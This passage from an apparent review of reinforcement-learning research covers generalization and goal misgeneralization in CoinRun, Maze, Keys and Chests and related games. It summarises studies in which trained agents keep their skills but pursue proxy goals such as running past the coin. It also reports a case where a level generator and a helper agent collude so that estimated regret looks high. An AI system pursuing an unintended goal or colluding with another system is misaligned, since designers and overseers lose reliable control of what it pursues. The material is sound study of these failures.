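The researchers checked this in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Giving the critic a separate output for each of two levels helped when gravity differed between them, but made no systematic difference when gravity was the same. Even with different gravity, having two outputs didn't help if all the data went to one of them, so the benefit came from knowing the level.

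In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot learned to walk on 100 terrains and was then tested on 100 new ones. Its average score on the new terrains was 90.7 with an ordinary critic and 190.4 with a critic that had a separate output for each terrain. Making the ordinary critic about five times as large didn't produce the same gain. When the actor also received the terrain number, scores collapsed on both old and new terrains.

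In Procgen, agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on 600 unseen ones. Separate outputs raised the average score by 40.8 percent, and a smaller adjustment to the critic for each level raised it by 21.2 percent. The first figure depends heavily on a few games. BossFight scores rose from 4.4 to 9.0, but the median gain across games was about 25 percent, and Heist and Plunder scores fell slightly.

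The researchers tested the agents on a mix of easy and hard levels and always used the agent's most probable action, a rule that can make scores very low. In Maze, agents with the ordinary critic scored 1.2 and those with separate outputs scored 1.5, while an agent that can't see the screen scores 5 at the easy setting. Some of the gains may therefore reflect how well the agents cope with this rule.

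The gains in Procgen have two possible explanations. More accurate predictions may give the actor better feedback, as in the small example. The shared layers could also become more useful to the actor, since the actor and critic share every layer except the last in these agents, and those layers no longer need to encode the level for the critic once it has a separate output for each level. Comparing level information in the shared layers with and without the separate outputs would test this second explanation. It can't fully explain why the method works, because the method also worked in BipedalWalker, where the actor and critic had separate networks.

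The method needs levels that come up repeatedly, so it would not work in the same form with an unlimited supply of levels, where the critic may see each one only once.

### Predicting generalization from the weights

A researcher has to watch an agent play to get level information. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) instead tried to predict an agent's score on unseen levels from its network's weights alone. The researchers trained many small agents, tested them on new levels, and trained a second network to predict those scores.

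One kind of predictor treated the weights as an image and looked for patterns in it. The other used summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest and smallest weights. In MiniGrid, the correlations between predicted and actual scores were 0.94 for the first and 0.89 for the second. In CoinRun, they were only 0.42 and 0.57. A correlation of 0.57 means that the predictions account for about a third of the variation in scores.

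These predictors don't necessarily detect overfitting. They predict an agent's score on new levels, not the gap between its scores on training levels and new ones, so they may partly reflect how well the agent has learned to play. The CoinRun agents trained for only 150,000 steps, and some may have learned much more than others in that time. Predicting the gap, or comparing agents with equal training scores, would better test whether the weights reveal memorization.

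The researchers also added the second predictor to PPO's training objective, rewarding the agent for having weights that the predictor associated with high scores. They kept the predictor fixed. Over 30 runs in each game, the modified agents did better on new levels than ordinary PPO agents and improved earlier in training. The researchers tried several strengths for this reward and kept the one that improved generalization most, which may make the gain look larger than it would be in a new game.

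## Does varied training teach the intended goal?

Varied training teaches the intended goal only if some of the variation separates that goal from others that would earn the same reward. Agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels could cross levels they had never seen, dodging enemies and jumping gaps. But when experimenters moved the coin away from its normal place at the right-hand end, the agents usually ran past it.

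### Two ways to fail

In an unfamiliar situation, an agent can lose its capabilities. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues) gives the example of a CoinRun agent that can no longer play competently after the contrast of its input image changes. An agent can also keep its capabilities but pursue a proxy goal, which is called goal misgeneralization.

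Let R be the intended reward, R′ some other reward, and π^R the policy that is best for R. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define goal misgeneralization by two conditions on the agent's policy π:

on the training levels, π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

on the test levels, π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ differs from π^R

In CoinRun, R rewards taking the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. The designers' reward is correct throughout, but an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly on it, despite having trained on it. This differs from the problem of a badly written reward, where the agent scores well by doing something nobody wanted.

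Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the requirement that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would get it to do so. Otherwise they count the failure as one of capability. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires the agent to remain capable, and proves that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

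The two failures can do different amounts of harm. An incompetent agent mostly causes accidents. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same project, argues that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the intended reward.

### Measuring whether behavior is goal-directed

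The definition assumes that we can tell when an agent is pursuing something. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues adapted a 2018 method called "agents and devices", which compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path an agent took. In the first, an agent is heading for a goal by a good route, with some random moves mixed in. In the second, a device is following a fixed rule that links what it observes to what it does. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

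p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

where η(R) is the weight given to goal R before seeing the path, and ε is the proportion of random moves. The probability under the second explanation, p_dev(τ), has the same form but sums over rules instead of goals. If p_agt is larger, the path looks goal-directed.

The researchers checked the method on artificial paths in a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The possible goals were all the accessible cells plus the intended goal, wherever it was. The device could see only what kind of cell was in front of it. There were four kinds of path:

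- A normal path went straight to the goal in its usual place.
- A misgeneralizing path went to the usual place after the goal had moved.
- An incapable path wandered at random for 50 steps, unless it happened to cross one memorized route, which it then followed.
- A robust path went straight to the goal wherever it was.

The method separated misgeneralizing paths from incapable ones, as intended. But the calculation has to cover every candidate goal and rule, which is manageable on a small grid and impractical for an agent that sees Procgen's images. The result also depends on which goals and rules the researcher includes. The game experiments therefore rely on simpler evidence of goal-directedness, which is that the agent keeps playing well and ending up in the same kind of place.

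### Moving the coin

Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of ordinary CoinRun at Procgen's hard setting. That many levels is plenty of variety by the standard of the level-count experiments. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The agent from *Understanding RL Vision* did the same, even though it had a coin detector.

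The researchers next trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of levels. They then tested the agents with the coin always placed randomly, and counted how often each one reached the end without the coin and how often it died or got stuck. Agents trained with 2 percent random coins (roughly 2,000 levels out of 100,000) reached the end without the coin about a third as often as agents trained with none. However, they also died or got stuck more often, so not all of the drop came from agents getting the coin.

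*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls levels like these distinguishing levels. An agent that pursues the proxy goal can lose reward in them, so training can push the agent away from that goal.

### The invisible coin

An agent that always runs right will often hit a randomly placed coin by accident. If it collects the coin in 60 percent of levels, it may look as if it has partly learned the intended goal. To check, researchers make the coin invisible but still collectible and run the same agent again. Any coins it collects now are accidents, so if it collects about as many as before, seeing the coin was not helping it.

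Shah and colleagues ran this test on an agent trained with the coin always at the end. Its average reward was almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder comparison, a program that picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The program took the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, and their trained agent did so in 59.13 percent. With 50,000 test levels, that difference is too large to be chance, but the trained agent may simply have survived longer because it could avoid monsters and lava. The invisible-coin test rules out this explanation because the same agent, with the same skills, plays in both conditions. Coin rates are also hard to compare across studies because the baselines differ, which Armstrong and colleagues give as the reason their figure is quite different from the original one.

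### Three reproductions

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in the same game with a different actor-critic algorithm (V-MPO), a network with memory, and nearly 100 million training levels, about a thousand times as many as in the original. They averaged results over ten runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level still went to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle.

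Agents learned to take coins anywhere in the level even when the coin's position in training varied over only the rightmost 20 percent. The experimenters placed the coin 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way along, so only about a third of the training levels had it at the very end. Koch and colleagues instead displaced the coin in just 2 percent of training levels, but let it appear anywhere in those levels. Both kinds of variety changed the agents' behavior substantially.

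In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reproduced the failure with PPO and then let the agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure. The expert was another agent, trained with the coin in random positions. The first agent rarely asked for help when it reached a coin in the middle of the level. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training.

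Trinh and colleagues also trained two helper programs to decide when to call the expert, this time on levels with misplaced coins. The helper given the game's image called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the numbers in the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without, and seemed to respond to ledges, where coins often were. They conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin.

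That claim is a little too strong, because the second helper may have ignored information about the coin if ledges were a good enough guide. A linear probe trained to find the coin would be a more direct test. The result also doesn't contradict the coin detector that Hilton and colleagues found in an earlier layer, because a network could detect the coin early on and discard the information later. Koch and colleagues' own maps of what influenced the critic's estimate also support this, since the end wall mattered a great deal and the coin only occasionally.

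### A remedy that needs the new levels

Armstrong and colleagues' study is the third reproduction, and it used the same 100,000 levels and 200 million steps as the original. In some test levels, their standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was behind the agent. They also proposed a proprietary remedy called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation).

An ACE agent first learns from the ordinary training levels which situations bring a reward. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it gets no reward, moving mostly right and saving pictures from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compares these pictures with those from the training levels and produces two guesses at what the reward was for, which turn out to be reaching the end and taking the coin. A person looks at an example of each and picks the right one. The agent then trains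 for 100,000 more steps on levels with random coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. A "prudent" version skips the human choice and pursues the average of the two guesses.

| Agent | Levels in which it took the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Program that moves right | 55.50 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70 |

The ACE agent turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind, so it had learned something about the intended goal. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The extra training was a two-thousandth of the original amount, which fits Shah and colleagues' requirement that the agent already have most of the skills it needs. But the standard agent got no practice on the new levels, so some of the ACE agent's gain could come from the practice itself. A fairer control would train the standard agent on those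 levels for another 100,000 steps, with a reward for reaching the end.

ACE could help a designer who already has recordings from the new levels but no reward signal for them. It needs those recordings because reaching the end and taking the coin always happen together in the original training levels, so the algorithm can't learn from those levels alone that these are two possible goals. A designer who had never thought of moving the coin, and had no examples of levels with it moved, could not have used ACE to discover the problem.

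### Cheese in the corner

The same failure appears in Maze, where the goal is to reach a piece of cheese. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on mazes that always had the cheese in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues extended this by training agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner. They used a larger region for each new agent, from 1 to 16 cells wide. The larger the region, the less often agents passed up cheese elsewhere in the maze. An agent that heads for the corner loses only a few steps when the region is small, because the cheese is never far away, but it loses more as the region grows.

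An agent can also learn to pursue each of the two goals some of the time. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examined an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was in a region 5 cells wide. When the cheese was outside that region, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

### Keys and Chests

In CoinRun and the corner version of Maze, the proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended one throughout training. The match is less close in Keys and Chests, which Koch and colleagues adapted from Heist. The agent explores a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while keys earn nothing by themselves. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

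In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The detour reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

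The agent's average reward was much lower in the test than in training, but this alone is weak evidence, because the number of chests it can open depends on how many keys and chests a level contains. The order in which it collected things is better evidence, though it also fits more than one description, such as "collect all the keys, then open the chests". The key collector still opens some chests, so its failure is milder than the one in CoinRun, where the agent often gets no reward.

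### Which kind of variety matters?

The experiments vary both the layout of the levels and the position of the coin. Training on different layouts teaches an agent where to jump, when to wait and how to find a route. It doesn't teach the agent what to look for if the coin is always in the same place relative to the layout. The agent also needs to train on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

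Goal misgeneralization can require more varied training layouts. An agent trained on only 100 CoinRun levels often fails new ones even with the coin in its usual place, so when it misses a displaced coin, it may just be unable to play the level. Only an agent that has learned to cross unfamiliar levels can reliably reach the wrong destination in them. Koch and colleagues list varied training among the conditions for this failure, along with a proxy that tracks the reward in training but diverges from it in the test.

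A cleaner test would vary the number of layouts and the placement of the coin separately. Agents trained on few layouts with randomly placed coins should look for the coin but often die on the way, while agents trained on many layouts with a fixed coin should survive but go to the wrong place. Existing studies cover only part of this comparison, but their results agree with these predictions.

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game without a fixed location to aim for. In Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples for reward, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. In longer test episodes, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters and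 behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training favored the coin over the end of the level, so one might object that it is unfair to call the agent's goal wrong. Koch and colleagues accept that the two were indistinguishable and say this is the problem they want to highlight. The designers knew which goal they meant, but the training levels didn't contain that information. Moving the coin during training is an easy fix once someone has thought of it, but Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to foresee every feature that stays constant in training and might change later.

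### Is "move right" a goal?

A more basic objection is that "goal" overstates what the CoinRun agent learned. The agent may have only a habit of moving right and some skill at avoiding obstacles. Koch and colleagues describe what it learned both as "move right" and as reaching the end of the level. Their test can't distinguish between the two, because moving right leads to the end in every level.

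Their reply relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps us predict what it will do. The goal doesn't have to be written anywhere in the network. Shah and colleagues likewise say their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it. By this standard, the agent's goal is to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, because only the first goal predicts its path.

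The objection is also weaker for the other games. The way to the upper right corner of a maze often leads left or down, so an agent that habitually moved in one direction would get stuck. The keys in Keys and Chests can be anywhere.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behavior in one maze fits all of them. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue it as any. They conclude that such tests measure only how well a chosen model fits the system. This is a serious problem for any claim about exactly which goal the CoinRun agent has, but we don't need to identify that goal to observe that the agent plays competently and leaves the coin behind.

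*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) avoids some of this difficulty by asking about one outcome at a time. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The paper applies this to published CoinRun results. When the coin is placed directly in front of the standard agent, it still goes to the end of the level, so it was not going there to get the coin. An agent trained with varied coin positions stops heading for the end, so it intended to get the coin.

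If "goal" were an empty label, an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects might be erratic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents that had learned to find one or two particular objects, such as a red cross, in generated mazes. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first in 100 episodes per pair. They then gave every object a score for each agent, so that

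P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the rest, where guessing would give about 50. Nothing in training had required the agents to rank objects consistently. A network that simply responds more strongly to crosses than to rings would also produce a consistent ranking, however, so the result supports using goals to predict what agents do without showing that the network represents a goal internally.

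## How rare can the levels be that expose a wrong goal?

Levels that expose a wrong goal can make up far less than 1 percent of the training levels if the training method searches for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares as low as one level in 100,000. They found that when levels came at random, agents needed a share of about 1 percent in one maze game and about 10 percent in two others to learn the right goal. They also proved two theorems about when training can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

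### Distinguishing levels and regret

In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. If the cheese is in the top left corner of a maze, for example, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. Training on such a level can't discourage an agent from heading for the corner.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal gets a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. For example, if walls cut off the corner, all policies are equally good at reaching it. The level counts even though one of these policies takes the cheese, because another does not.

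The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment, where people use the finished agent. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

The regret of a policy π in a level θ is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected return for the intended goal. If the best policy earns 0.95 and the agent earns 0.05, the agent's regret is 0.9. If no route leads to the cheese, its regret is zero whatever it does.

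### Why training can overlook rare levels

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average return over the training levels. In practice it stops somewhere short of the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat it as returning any policy within some distance ε of the best average. Let V*(train) and V*(deploy) be the best possible averages in training and deployment, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem on average return then says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with

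V(π; train) ≥ V*(train) − ε

V(π; deploy) < V*(deploy) − βC

and this policy is the best possible one for the proxy goal in deployment.

The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal, at the expense of the intended goal wherever it can. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

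Suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, and a proxy-seeking agent loses 0.9 in each of these and nothing in the others. Its average loss in training is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If training stops once an agent's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this agent. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the agent loses 0.9 per level.

With these numbers, more than about 2.2 percent of training levels would have to distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one to rule out an agent that always pursues the proxy. Even 10 percent would not rule out an agent that pursues it in two out of every nine of those levels.

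The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The policies within 0.02 of the best average also include ones that always go for the cheese, and the theorem doesn't predict which kind training will find. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Their theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and they observed such jumps in a grid world. If heading for the corner is simpler than finding the cheese, an agent might learn to do that first and never learn to find the cheese if training stops too soon.

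### Training where regret is highest

An alternative is to train the agent against an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. The agent then tries to make even that regret small. This objective, minimax expected regret, is

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

where Λ is a mix of levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret over that mix.

In the example, the adversary would pick only distinguishing levels. The proxy-seeking agent's average regret would rise from 0.009 to 0.9, so training that gets within 0.02 of this objective's minimum could not produce that agent.

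The theorem on regret makes this general. If a policy's highest regret is within ε of the minimum, then

V(π; deploy) ≥ V*(deploy) − ε

for any mix of levels in deployment. The share α doesn't appear at all. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so a perfect policy would have no regret anywhere. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in every level. The researchers also proved the converse: a policy that is within ε of the best return on every possible mix must be within ε of minimizing its highest regret.

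The guarantee is weaker if the adversary is imperfect. If it finds levels whose regret is only within 0.1 of the highest, the agent in the example may lose up to 0.12 instead of 0.02.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look the same at first but require opposite opening moves. No agent can avoid regret in both, so the adversary may keep picking them even when the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe how this can stall learning in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* and propose a refined objective. In CoinRun the agent sees only the part of the level around it, so the simple form of the guarantee would not apply there.

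Picking levels where the agent scores badly doesn't work, because it favors levels that can't be solved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, where about 18 percent of ordinary levels have no route to the cheese. For most values of α, such levels made up about 80 percent of those the adversary had stored. The agents didn't even learn to play ordinary levels. An unsolvable level gives the lowest possible score but no regret, so an adversary that measures regret correctly doesn't favor it.

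### Three games and three training methods

The researchers built three games modeled on those Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen. Each takes place in a maze of 13 by 13 cells, and the agent, a mouse, sees the whole maze as a stack of binary grids called channels.

| Game | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
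| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The sorting is approximate, especially in Keys and Chests, where the best route depends on the exact layout. The researchers then trained agents with PPO, choosing the levels in three ways:

- Domain randomization generates a new batch of levels at random for each round of training. A share α of them are distinguishing.
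- Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two thirds of the rounds, it generates new levels and estimates the agent's regret on them without training on them. In the others, it trains the agent on stored levels, favoring those with high regret, and updates the estimates. Levels with low regret drop out of the store.
- ACCEL also keeps a store, but after each round of training it makes edited copies of the levels it has just used. It applies 12 small random changes to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the copies with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

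Both replay and ACCEL need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return in a level. The researchers compared two estimators. "Max-latest" is the highest return the agent has ever had in that level minus its current average return there. "Oracle-latest" subtracts the same average from the best possible return, computed exactly.

In the cheese games, the exact calculation finds the shortest path to the cheese. If the path has d steps, the best return is 0.999^(d−1), or about 0.98 for 20 steps. In Keys and Chests, a program compares 21,600 orders for collecting the keys and chests. Few real tasks have such solvers, so oracle-latest is a better estimator than researchers usually have.

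Max-latest can miss the levels that expose a wrong goal. If the mouse has never found the cheese in a maze, its highest return and its current average return are both zero. The estimated regret is then zero, as it would be if the mouse had mastered the maze, although the true regret may be 0.98.

### The measured thresholds

Agents trained for 200 million steps in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The values of α ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 included for comparison. The researchers then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

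To prevent goal misgeneralization, domain randomization needed about 10 percent distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, agents still played non-distinguishing levels well, but in distinguishing ones they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

The regret-based methods generally worked with smaller shares of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any of these methods learned the intended goal at 1 percent, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle estimator performed well in all three games at every share above zero. A run of 200 million steps involves about 1.6 million newly generated levels, so only about 16 of them would have been distinguishing at the smallest nonzero share.

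These methods succeeded because the adversary nearly always chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. Replay can use only levels that the generator has already supplied, while ACCEL can also make variants of the few distinguishing levels it finds. Replay with max-latest was the weakest combination. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits place the cheese anywhere, the agent learned the intended goal even at α = 0, with the edits supplying the distinguishing levels.

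In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomization. An agent rarely gets a high return by luck on a level with three chests, so max-latest underestimates the regret of such levels. ACCEL then copied the wrong levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom to change the mix of levels was a disadvantage because biased estimates guided it.

The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run, since they play extra episodes to score levels. Domain randomization might catch up with longer training, and in Cheese on a Dish the researchers extended it to 1,500 million steps. At a share of 0.1 percent, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. This fits the theorem on average return, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best average. But at lower shares the extra training helped little, and the agents remained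 worse than those that most regret-based methods produced in 200 million steps.

### Better estimates of regret

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that existing regret estimators miss challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their own measure, maximized negative advantage, did better and would be worth trying in Keys and Chests, where estimation was the weak point.

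Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate agent to estimate the best possible return. PAIRED, which introduced regret-based level design in 2020, already does something similar. Its generator searches for levels where a second agent does well and the main agent does poorly. But the generator and the second agent can collude, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes for a robotics task. Once the generator can distinguish the two agents, it gives the second agent trivial tasks and the main agent impossible ones. The estimated regret is then high, even though the main agent can't learn anything from its tasks.

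Other work, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), replaces regret with learnability. A level is learnable if the agent solves it sometimes but not reliably. Choosing levels this way avoids unsolvable ones without needing to know the best possible return. It might also expose a proxy goal if the agent sometimes reaches the cheese by accident. But a level where the agent always walks past the cheese would score as low as an impossible one. Max-latest has the same weakness.

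### Why did 2 percent help so much in CoinRun?

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels. That share is between the 1 percent and 10 percent that domain randomization needed in the mazes, but the thresholds measure slightly different things. CoinRun agents trained with 2 percent still sometimes ran past the coin, while the maze figures are roughly the shares below which scores on distinguishing levels began to fall.

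The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between CoinRun and Cheese in the Corner. Agents trained for 200 million steps in both, so 2 percent in CoinRun is about 4 million steps with random coins, and 10 percent in the maze is about 20 million steps with moved cheese. The training settings may matter more. The maze agents had a tenth of the CoinRun agents' learning rate, and in the cheese games they also had a tenth of the bonus for varying their actions. Slower learning and less exploration could both make it harder to learn from rare levels.

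The layout of the levels could matter too. A CoinRun agent that hits coins by accident has a chance to learn that they bring the reward, whereas a mouse heading for the corner of a maze may never go near the cheese. But accidental coins also reduce how much reward the agent loses by ignoring coins, which weakens the pressure to change its behavior.

In Keys and Chests, an agent may lose less reward by pursuing the proxy goal. Collecting unnecessary keys mostly delays the chests, and at a discount of 0.999, a delay of 20 steps reduces a chest's value by only 2 percent. The loss is much larger if the episode reaches its limit of 128 steps before the agent opens the chests. When the agent loses little reward on each distinguishing level, more of these levels are needed to affect the average.

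The threshold can change a good deal even when the levels stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from Cheese on a Dish, where the researchers changed only what the agent sees. In the main experiments, six channels showed the dish and one showed the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn about. With a single channel for each, even domain randomization was fairly resistant to the proxy goal when only a small share of levels exposed it. Adding channels for the dish made it much more vulnerable. The 2 percent figure from CoinRun therefore isn't a safe minimum for other games.

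Distinguishing levels also don't need to cover every goal position the agent will face. In one experiment, the rare levels placed the cheese only within a square around the corner, and regret-based training still taught some agents to find it elsewhere. Shah and colleagues also found that a narrow range of coin positions was enough in CoinRun, but the displaced coins weren't rare in that experiment.

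Nobody appears to have replicated the maze thresholds or tried regret-based training on CoinRun with misplaced coins. A direct comparison would train agents with and without regret-based methods on the same CoinRun levels, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin from 0.001 to 10 percent.

### What the method takes for granted

A designer can use regret-based training without knowing what the proxy goal is, which is an advantage over moving the coin by hand.

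But the generator or the edits must be able to produce distinguishing levels. The original CoinRun generator can't, so an adversary could search all of its levels without finding one that separates the coin from the end. The theorem on regret covers any mix of the available levels, but not levels outside that set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned models of the world can supply a very wide range of situations, though that range may still leave out the one needed to expose a wrong goal.

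The reward must also be right in the distinguishing levels. This is easy in a maze, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. In a more complicated task, a designer may write the reward with ordinary situations in mind and get it wrong in unusual ones. The adversary could then concentrate training on the levels where the reward is wrong. ACE, the method Armstrong and colleagues proposed for CoinRun, doesn't assume that the reward is right in the distinguishing levels, but it requires another way to choose between the possible goals.

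Even a correct measure of regret doesn't show how harmful a failure is, because it compares the agent only with the best possible policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected return from a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants, such as a *Minecraft* world filled with random blocks. They count an outcome as more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline toward the orthogonal value. In their grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has fallen about halfway.

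By that standard, the mouse in the corner does no harm, because when it misses the cheese it earns nothing, the same as a mouse that never moved.

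## Why does an agent learn one wrong goal rather than another?

When several goals earn the same reward in training, an agent tends to learn the one whose features its network picks up most easily from the input. Earlier training and chance also matter. Langosco and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn a proxy goal because the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often on the way to the reward. The evidence for the first reason is better, although what counts as simple depends heavily on how the game presents its images to the network.

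### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, placed randomly so that the agent could not find it by learning a location. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The reward in training was always both yellow and a line, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

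The agent in the original test seemed to care more about color than shape, but it may often have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about 20 percent of the time.

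They built a simpler version with mazes of 5 by 5 cells, pure colors, and no dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. A run took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to find a yellow line and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. Agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20 percent of the time, so choosing an object 80 percent of the time counted as a full preference for it.

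Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the gem, and most still played well. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer find their way at all.

The proposed cause is the way images store color. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both. If it relies on the green channel, it can hardly see a red line, so it goes to the gem. It can see a green line as clearly as the gem, so it may choose between them by shape.

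The maze's background textures are brighter in some color channels than in others, which could favor one channel. So the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, and agents choosing between a red line and a green one split about evenly. The strength of an agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

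Much about the agents' preferences remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. Another 100 agents trained on a red line against black, where only the red channel shows the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization, but when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly, and they have no explanation for the split.

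### What can a few runs show?

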